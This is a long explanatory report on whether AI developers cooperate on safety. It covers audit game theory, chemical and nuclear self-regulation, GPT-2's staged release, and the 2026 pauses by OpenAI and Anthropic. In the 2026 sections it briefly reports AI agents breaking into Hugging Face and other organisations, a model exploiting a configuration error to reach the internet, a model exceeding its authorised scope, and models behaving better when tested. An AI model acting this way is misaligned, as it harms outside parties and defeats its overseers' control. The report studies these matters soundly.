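Evidence about the rival does not help in the prisoner's dilemma. There the audit has to change the payoffs. Suppose that both companies undergo the strict audit and that failing it costs 3 in fines and lost customers. A careless company fails 80% of the time and so loses 2.4 on average, while a careful one loses 0.15. Subtracting these losses from the earlier payoffs (4 and 0 for a careful company, 5 and 2 for a careless one) gives:

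| | Rival careful | Rival careless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company careful | 3.85 | −0.15 |
| Company careless | 2.6 | −0.4 |

Being careful is now the better choice whatever the rival does. If failing carried no penalty, the same audit wouldn't change the dilemma in a single round. If the companies expect further rounds, though, evidence is useful even without fines, because a company can't retaliate against a breach it hasn't noticed. Avin and colleagues argued more generally that audits build trust only if people trust the auditors and failing has real consequences.

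Evidence that a company is careful could also make it less costly to stay careful while rivals cut corners, because the proof might win over customers. But if companies have to pay for the audits, being careful becomes a little less profitable.

None of the ten recommendations would have penalized anyone. That makes sense if most developers are in the first kind of game, and Haydn Belfield, one of the lead authors, seems to have thought they were. In *Leading researchers co-author unique report proposing ten mechanisms for more AI developers*, an announcement by CSER, his research centre at Cambridge, he said that almost all developers wanted to act responsibly but that it had been unclear what they could do in practice. If he was right, tools and pilots might help a great deal, but if developers were in a prisoner's dilemma, someone else would have to impose penalties.

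### What verification cannot do

Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that not every important claim can be verified, and that the easiest claims to verify tend to be narrow. It is easier to check how a system scored on one safety test than whether it is safe, which is what most people want to know. A developer could therefore prove many narrow claims about a system without showing that it is safe.

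People may also not ask for the evidence. Consumers who say they care about privacy often choose a product for its convenience or brand. Even when evidence shows that a developer's claim was false, the people it harmed may have too little political power to act. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues thought regulation would have to make developers provide evidence for their important claims and restrict the use of AI where safeguards were inadequate. The Partnership on AI likewise called the mechanisms insufficient without formal regulation.

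In an appendix on military AI, Brundage and colleagues looked at arms control, where no higher authority can enforce agreements. They thought agreements were more likely to last when the line between permitted and prohibited weapons was clear, the weapon seemed more horrible than useful, states could check on one another, and only a few states had to take part. AI companies in 2020 were few enough to meet the last condition, but they had no agreed line between adequate and inadequate testing, and a more capable model was very useful to its owner. Even with verification, some arms control treaties collapsed as more countries acquired the technology, and the Syrian government killed civilians with chemical weapons despite one of the most successful bans in the history of arms control.

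## The case that voluntary norms would not hold

AI companies' promises were not legally binding, whereas some arms control treaties collapsed even though they had bound the governments that signed them. Critics doubted that the promises would restrain companies once restraint became expensive, and some argued that companies made them to prevent binding laws.

### Ethics washing

Technology policy researcher Ben Wagner suggested in 2018 that ethics had become the new form of industry self-regulation. According to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger said that technology firms were paying for academic research to create an illusion of action and so stall real regulation.

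Governments can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that cost companies little, or restrict it outright. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argued in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019) that the industry could accept either of the first two, and that talk of ethics kept the debate confined to them. In 2019 San Francisco and three other cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that would require measures such as tests for bias. A large firm may even prefer a mild law to none, because it can afford the staff to comply and a smaller rival may struggle.

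Askell and colleagues interpreted Microsoft's call for rules on facial recognition more kindly, as the response of a company whose safeguards might not pay for themselves without regulation or liability. Both interpretations could be right, since a company can sincerely want a rule that binds its rivals and also prefer that rule to a ban.

Ochigame also described a dispute inside the Partnership on AI, which the Media Lab had joined. In late 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on a California bill that expanded the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues thought courts should not use these tools at all. The statement instead listed minimum requirements for using them responsibly, though the final version added that many experts opposed detaining anyone on a score alone. The lab's director complained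 privately that the Partnership had weakened the lab's objections, but the lab remained a member. Ochigame, who was a party to the dispute, conceded that none of the major companies in the Partnership sold pretrial tools. The episode is therefore weaker evidence that a joint body protects its funders' profits than that it softens its critics' views.

The AI Now Institute at New York University wanted binding rules, even though it had taken money from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind. In its 2018 report, it asked governments to give sector regulators more power to audit and monitor AI, and called for strict regulation of facial recognition. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), Elettra Bietti criticised both companies that used ethics as a shield and people who dismissed moral argument because companies had abused it.

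Economists had studied whether voluntary programmes changed what companies did in older industries, which is easier than establishing the companies' motives from outside.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry was already losing public support, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of people with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. Most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so each company had reason to worry about the others' conduct.

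In 1989 the chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. The programme's six codes contained over 100 management practices but no targets for cutting emissions. Companies set their own and assessed their own progress. By the time King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits how competitors can punish one another.

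King and Lenox saw two ways the programme could fail. Heavy polluters might join to use its good reputation as cover, and members might adopt the codes on paper without doing the expensive work. But it might succeed without penalties if embarrassment in front of peers, new norms and shared know-how improved members' behaviour. Advocates of cooperation norms in AI hoped for something similar.

To find out, they used data on the toxic emissions that US factories had to report to the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

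Firms that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but members did not improve faster than non-members. In one type of analysis they improved more slowly, though that gap lost statistical significance in a model that controlled for fixed differences between firms. The study is therefore better evidence that the program did not help than that it did harm.

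Comparing members with non-members is difficult because companies choose whether to join. If those that find pollution hardest to reduce join to get help, the programme will seem less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might push its owner into the programme. The owner's Louisiana plant would then become a member too, but the pressure in New Jersey would not directly change how much it pollutes.

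A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution fell by about 4% a year across the sample, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a somewhat different sample and measured pollution relative to plant size. It found no average improvement, and found increases of 7 to 9% in only a few tests. The 15.9% figure therefore deserves less confidence than the finding that members did no better than non-members.

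The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A different statistical method gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100. The results for accidents and emissions may differ because a company bears much of the loss when its own plant explodes, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. If AI is similar, voluntary norms should do more to prevent failures that embarrass a developer in front of its customers than harms that fall on other people.

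In 2005 the association made independent certification compulsory, which let economists test whether outside checks would make its program effective. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

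These results are a warning about the 2020 report's approach as well as about unaudited promises, because a certifier who checks for the right procedures may pass a company that still pollutes heavily.

Researchers could discover this only because the law required factories to report their emissions. King and Lenox thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI was such an industry in 2020, because developers had no comparable duty to report how their systems behaved.

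### The nuclear industry's exception

US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every US nuclear utility belongs to it. INPO's inspectors were visiting 104 reactors every two years when a commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for the oil industry, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

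In a 2015 talk, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, INPO's former head described how the organization worked. Experienced people from other plants join the inspections, and INPO gives each plant a numerical grade and discusses the findings with the plant's chief executive. The grades are confidential but can affect a plant's insurance premiums.

INPO is a private body, but it could rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator that can close a plant. King and Lenox reported that INPO had twice shown its own assessments to the NRC, and that in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown. They cited Joseph Rees, whose book *Hostages of Each Other* describes INPO as a surprising success and who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Jack Devanney, who writes a pro-nuclear blog, gives more credit to insurance. Under US law the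 plants effectively insure one another against accidents, and a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get cover.

The evidence that INPO works is less rigorous than the evidence on Responsible Care. Every company in the industry joined INPO at about the same time, which left no non-members for comparison, so the case rests largely on industry-wide improvement and the judgement of people who know the industry. INPO has also had failures, such as the one at the Davis-Besse plant, where workers found in 2002 that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel. Sullivan reports in *US nuclear regulator lets industry write rules* that only a pencil-thin layer of stainless steel was holding back the radioactive coolant, and that NRC officials had delayed an inspection partly to spare the plant's finances.

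| | Responsible Care | INPO | AI norms in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 firms | All 26 nuclear utilities | A few large laboratories, with no binding membership |
| Checks | Self-assessment, then certification from 2005 | Inspections every two years | Mostly none from outside |
| Penalty for failing | None in practice up to 2000 | Regulator, insurers, pressure from peers | Damage to reputation |
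| Competition | Companies compete for customers | Limited, because utilities are regional | Intense |
| Trade secrets | Some | Almost none | Many |

AI companies were like nuclear utilities in that they were few and shared a reputation, but in most other respects they were closer to chemical companies. INPO's former head said other industries had trouble copying it because nuclear utilities competed little, used nearly identical technology and had no secrets. Insurance Journal (2010) reported that the oil spill commission's staff thought a safety body for drilling would need the power to impose sanctions and should not be run by a lobbying group. None of the AI proposals of 2018 to 2020 included a body with the power to impose sanctions.

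### Whether talk of a race brings one about

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge had a separate objection, to the way people described the problem. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), they warned that talk of a race could do damage even if no race was under way, because it encourages developers and governments to cut corners and makes it harder for them to talk to each other. They preferred to present AI as a shared project that could benefit everyone.

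Askell and colleagues recognised a similar danger in their own paper. They assumed that companies cared only about profit to analyse a worst case, but they thought the assumption implausible and warned that it could be self-fulfilling. In the stag hunt, where the threshold for trust was two-thirds, a company that is 70% sure its rival will be careful will be careful too. If a year of headlines about an AI race lowers its confidence to 60%, it will start cutting corners even though its rival has done nothing new.

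The criticism that talk of a race makes a race more likely also applies to sceptics of voluntary norms, because telling every developer that the others will break their promises makes each more likely to break its own. But softer language would not get developers out of a prisoner's dilemma, and avoiding talk of a race could even hide the need for penalties.

### The reply to the sceptics

The cooperation paper and the 2020 report both treated voluntary measures as a complement to regulation, so their position is compatible with much of the evidence from chemicals and nuclear power. Voluntary practice can also serve as a model for later law. The NRC, for example, relies on INPO's accreditation of training programmes, so it did not have to build its own system. A few years of voluntary AI audits could likewise have given legislators a tested method to require.

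A voluntary programme can survive even if some companies shirk. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe a theoretical model by Dawson and Segerson in which enough companies keep cutting pollution to maintain the programme's credibility, because stricter regulation would cost them more. But this works only if companies expect the programme's failure to lead to regulation. *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, similarly suggested that the majority's voluntary compliance may depend on coercing the few who would otherwise free-ride.

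Sceptics could answer that voluntary practice sometimes replaces law instead of preparing for it. The Union of Concerned Scientists opposed replacing some of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's engineering inspections with self-assessments by plant operators, because it considered independent oversight the public's most reliable protection. Ochigame likewise feared that AI companies would offer principles as a reason to put off legislation.

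### The questions in dispute

The cases for cooperation, for verification and for law imply different expectations about how developers will behave when nobody compels them.

- Will a developer bear a cost alone, for instance by delaying a profitable model while its rivals release theirs? Askell and colleagues thought this could be rational if the developer expected others to follow. Sceptics expected restraint to end when it became expensive.
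- Will developers admit outsiders who can find serious fault with them? The 2020 report assumed that careful developers would want to prove their care. The chemical industry took more than a decade to require outside certification, and then showed little measurable benefit from it.
- Will they pay their critics? A bounty is cheap compared with a delayed release, so even a company that cares mainly about its image might offer one. The harder test is whether it pays for findings that it would rather not hear.
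- Will they disclose failures that nobody else has noticed? Nuclear operators share such information, but they have few secrets and little to fear from one another as competitors.
- Will competitors sustain a common body that can criticise the companies funding it? Ochigame's experience suggested that it would soften its criticism, while INPO's inspectors give their own funders bad grades.
- Does any of this work without law? Sceptics thought that neither trust nor better evidence would be enough unless someone could punish a developer that broke its word.

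## Whether developers hold back when rivals do not

A developer that delays a model to make it safer bears the losses from the delay alone, while its rivals gain time to catch up. The best-known early test of whether a company would accept such a delay came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld most of it.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam or abuse in bulk. It therefore released only a much smaller version and withheld the training data and training code. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was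 right.

At first OpenAI had no schedule for releasing the larger versions. In May it announced a "staged release", in which it would publish them one at a time so that people could study the effects of each before the next came out.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | Published the smallest version |
| May | 355 million | Published this version and began sharing the two larger ones with partners |
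| August | 774 million | Published this version and a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased systems |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published the full model |

Four universities and institutes studied the larger versions of GPT-2 for OpenAI. In one group surveyed by Cornell researchers, 72% found GPT-2 news articles picked by a person from a larger set credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect the model's text.

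OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but judged this too low to rely on. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one article in a hundred were machine-written, then out of 10,000 articles it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 written by people. About five of every six flags would be wrong.

OpenAI published the full version of GPT-2. A Cornell team had found that people rated its text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it conceded that it could not know of every threat.

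By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a similar model over five times as large. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling also replicated GPT-2 that month.

Several groups nevertheless followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided not to release the large GPT-2 model. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of their text generator, Grover. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a version of its generator that was about as large as those already public. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". It was difficult partly because OpenAI often did not know whom to approach at another organisation about an unreleased system,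 or how to discuss one without giving away secrets.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model annoyed many researchers, who could not check the company's results without the code and training details. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2 (2019)*, a post on the site of the teaching group fast.ai, set out a case for publication. Its writer thought this case had received too little attention, but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

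OpenAI mainly replied that withholding the model would limit who could copy it at first and give everyone else time to prepare. The replications support both sides. Withholding could not keep the model from capable people for long, but the Brown students needed about six months, and OpenAI's partners used that time. But the critics had a good point about defence. OpenAI itself said it was publishing the full model partly to help people detect its output, and its tests had shown that detectors worked better after training on text from larger models.

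By November 2019 other groups had published larger language models, and OpenAI said it was finishing its staged release of GPT-2 mainly to give the field a complete test case. OpenAI had held back while some rivals did not, but GPT-2 was not a product, so the nine-month delay cost it little revenue. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a company will do when a delay is expensive.

### From publication norms to paid access

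Between the first two stages of the GPT-2 release, the Partnership on AI held a dinner with OpenAI about publication norms, and it later ran a project on them. In 2021 it recommended that researchers consider the possible harms of their work early and disclose them, and that conferences and journals consider these harms in peer review. This advice suited academics better than companies, which were starting to sell their largest models without publishing them.

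In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through a paid interface. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's answer, but did not get its weights (the trained parameters). This resembled the central access that *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had suggested in 2018. In June 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, which were direct competitors, published joint principles for deploying language models. The principles were to prohibit misuse, reduce unintentional harm, and work with the people a model might affect. They mostly concerned how to run a model, and none of the three companies promised to delay one.

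A paid interface allows a company to watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw a faulty model. It also allows the company to charge for every use and keep its methods from competitors. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had warned about this mixture of motives. A company's choices are better evidence of its motives than its statements alone. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2 but eventually gave it away, so profit is a poor explanation for the delay. A company that keeps a model's weights secret but sells access to anyone from the first day may have good security reasons, but it gives up no sales.

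Delaying sales as well is better evidence of concern about safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, recounts that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. That is his estimate, but the company did give up several months of general sales.

A developer can test a model with selected outsiders before publishing its weights, but once the weights are public it cannot take them back or stage the release any further. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release (2023)*. Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have all published the weights of major models.

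Staged release also gives the developer power over its critics, because the developer decides who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) pointed out that outside auditors might fear losing that access if they published unflattering results, and proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide instead. Developers have generally kept the decision for themselves.

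Staged release merits the grade "common", although its form has changed. Developers now seldom release a family of models from smallest to largest over several months. They more often give a new model to selected users first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and Google with Gemini 4 Argon that autumn. But companies often release models to everyone immediately, and they have no common standard for how long each stage lasts.

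### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that developers might race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without time for adequate precautions. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

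In the Oxford race model, a leader cuts back on safety because a close rival might overtake it. If the rival stops competing, the leader can take full care without being overtaken. OpenAI's promise to stop competing also gave other projects a reason to be careful, because OpenAI would help only a project it considered safe.

But the promise left OpenAI to judge a competitor's values and chances of success. Few companies would readily conclude that a rival was both more advanced and trustworthy enough. The clause also did not limit how hard OpenAI could compete in the years before the trigger.

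OpenAI has never publicly invoked the assist clause. The clause remained in the Charter when the company restructured in 2025, but the principles Altman published in April 2026 contain nothing like it. An article on index.vn called the omission a complete reversal on competition. The Charter may still have some standing, since Willison (2026), a software developer, consulted it that same month to trace how OpenAI had defined AGI. OpenAI does not seem to have formally withdrawn the promise, but a rival would be unwise to count on it. No other leading developer has adopted an equivalent, so the clause gets the grade "not taken up".

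### Promises to pause

Later promises concerned a company's own models. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company will not deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must have safeguards even while developing the model. In principle, this promise to hold back applies whatever rivals are doing.

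The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the decision, and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the danger. The reasoning is that one company's caution achieves less if the same capability is already available elsewhere. But every developer can reason this way, so the least careful one lowers the standard for all.

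Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in version 3.0 in February 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its account *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

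The new policy makes caution depend on the size of a company's lead, as in the Oxford model. If several companies are close together, none has a significant lead, so none has to pause. The model predicts the greatest danger in that situation.

In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers did the same "in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Lawfare). OpenAI took a different position the same week, saying that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

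Anthropic's new pledge was reciprocal, as Askell and colleagues would have predicted of a company that wants to cooperate but does not trust its rivals. But if two companies each promise to slow down when the other does, both can keep their promises without ever slowing down. One has to move first, or they have to agree on a date, and such an agreement could raise antitrust problems. Tech Trenches called Anthropic's offer a pledge that the company would never have to keep because one of its rivals would never slow down.

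### The pauses of 2026

Within two months OpenAI had paused some of its training, though reciprocity had little to do with it. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. It slowed work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

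*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and introduced monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The burden was substantial, and the episode is some evidence that a written threshold can restrain a company, but the break-in makes it hard to know how strictly OpenAI would otherwise have applied its rule.

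Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks that summer after its models had breached outside organisations during tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused again on 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The company set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out, fixed what they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

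Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. No rival had agreed to withhold anything in return. However, a model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and OpenAI had recently suffered two embarrassing incidents, so it could have made the same decision for commercial reasons.

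In late July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Fortune (2026), which put the number of signatories at over 1,200, listed Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among them. The signatories did not promise to slow down themselves, and their signatures are stronger evidence of their fears than of what their employers would do.

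Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described two obstacles to a slowdown: roughly 40% of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI, and companies and policymakers feared that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, tried to answer who should move first. He called for developers to admit embedded evaluators, for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and for governments to coordinate globally. Anthropic would take only the first of these steps alone. He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had, but that an extra year or two would be useful in 2026. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version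 of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

The four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, noted that any of them could have slowed down at any time, and that their proposals depended on the others and partly on government. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's ideas. New releases do not prove that a company is developing its next model faster, but there was little sign that the endorsements had changed any company's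 schedule.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, although no incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better against theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. The company was prepared to wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei claimed that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, a six-week delay would take up nearly half the lead.

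Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists other sacrifices. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving over 100 more. It was also trying out a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making the next one more capable. Amodei wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly indicates how much more restraint he thought companies could bear if it applied to all of them, although he presented the 14 days as a first experiment.

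In February Anthropic reserved the right to continue development unless it had a significant lead. In November it delayed a major training run, even though its chief executive described the race as close. This was more cautious than its written policy required.

Outsiders could not easily check Anthropic's pretraining delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and be spending the time on their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that Amodei acknowledged that smaller research continued during the delay and would recover part of the lost time.

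A critical post on Tech Trenches lends the claim some support. Tech Trenches complained that the delay was old news, because Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors in October, before its shares began trading. But a company can face legal penalties for a false statement in a share prospectus, as Tech Trenches acknowledged, so the disclosure is stronger evidence of the delay than an essay would be. Tech Trenches also noted that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement. An index was adding the company that day, which may explain much of the rise, but investors evidently did not regard a six-week delay as a disaster.

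In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hoped that other companies would copy Anthropic, and described a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread without any agreement. When recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies usually became more interested in the practice. A norm could plausibly spread this way if adopting it hurts a company less than losing good staff, but it is less clear that this would work for a six-week delay. Amodei thought only law could make every company comply.

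Amodei's rivals answered the same day with their own proposals. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested shared limits on how far AI could surpass humans, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a global pact to keep AI under human control, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Neither company matched Anthropic's delay. David Sacks, who co-chaired the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture" because large developers could afford the rules more easily than small ones.

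Others thought Amodei did not go far enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wanted the United States to pause first and then try hard to negotiate an international deal.

Amodei still considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believed companies could build it safely. Only the first depends on what rivals do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi therefore wanted him to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone. If he would, the obstacle is trust, which verification could help to remove. Otherwise, even perfect evidence about rivals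 would not persuade him to stop, and cooperation could at most slow the race.

### How far restraint has spread

| Episode | What prompted it | Did it depend on rivals? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fear of misuse | No |
| OpenAI's pause, summer 2026 | An incident and the company's own safety framework | No |
| Anthropic's pause, summer 2026 | Incidents | No |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | An incident | No |
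| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in internal tests | No |
| Endorsements of a slower pace, September 2026 | Amodei's essay | Yes, but no joint slowdown followed |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | A higher standard that it set itself | No |

Mutual slowing, in which developers hold back because others do, gets the grade "not taken up". By early December 2026 the companies had endorsed it, but none had publicly delayed a model in return for a rival's delay. Pauses by single companies would count as "piloted" if the scale covered them, since OpenAI and Anthropic had tried several. No US law required developers to slow down.

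The record only partly supports each side of the older dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted real disadvantages while their rivals carried on, which is more than sceptics had expected. However, most of the pauses followed an accident, and they lasted days or weeks. Other developers have so far followed mainly with statements, which is less than Askell and colleagues had hoped.

Anthropic's postponed training run could provide better evidence. If independent evaluators recorded the planned start date and the standard Anthropic had to meet, outsiders could tell a delay from an ordinary gap between projects. If Google or OpenAI then put off a comparable run without an accident of its own, and resumed only when Anthropic did, the hopeful case would be much stronger. If Anthropic instead started before meeting its standard because a competitor was pulling ahead, that would be an example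 of what the sceptics predicted.

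## Whether developers let outsiders test and audit them

Outsiders can't check when a company began training a model unless the company shows them its records. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues asked developers to run red team exercises and share their methods, and called for a task force on third-party audits.

By auditing, they meant a structured check of an organisation's behaviour against principles, regulations or norms. They described four forms it could take:

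- An independent body audits developers, with government backing to police and punish them.
- Government agencies do all the auditing themselves.
- One or more private expert organisations do it.
- A company audits itself and publishes some of the results.

Most of the scrutiny that developers have since accepted comes from private organisations and their own staff, who cannot punish a developer that fails.

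Testing a model is narrower than auditing a company. A tester might give a model a hundred hacking tasks and count how many it completes. An auditor starts from a company's claim, for instance that it monitors every AI agent its engineers use, and looks for evidence against it in logs, code and interviews. The hacking results wouldn't show whether that claim is true, since a model could fail every task at a company that monitors nothing.

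Even a model that passes a test can give dangerous answers in use. If a tester holds 300 conversations with a model and gets no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Over a million similar conversations a day, that would be 10,000 dangerous answers. The calculation also assumes that real conversations resemble the test and that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, thought it very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the settings of the test.

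### Red teaming

In 2020 a growing number of AI laboratories had red teams, but few had staff who understood the relevant kinds of attack. Brundage and colleagues suggested that red teamers from different companies form a professional community. It could publish good practices, study cases together and spread the cost so that smaller firms could benefit. They expected companies to worry about protecting their secrets, and warned that a shared approach might leave every developer with the same blind spots.

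The outside testing of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, set a pattern for later models. OpenAI recruited over 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, and summarised their findings in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards. It also gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, to see whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself without human help. ARC's preliminary finding was that the model could not do so effectively. However, ARC could not train the model further for the task and did not test the final version.

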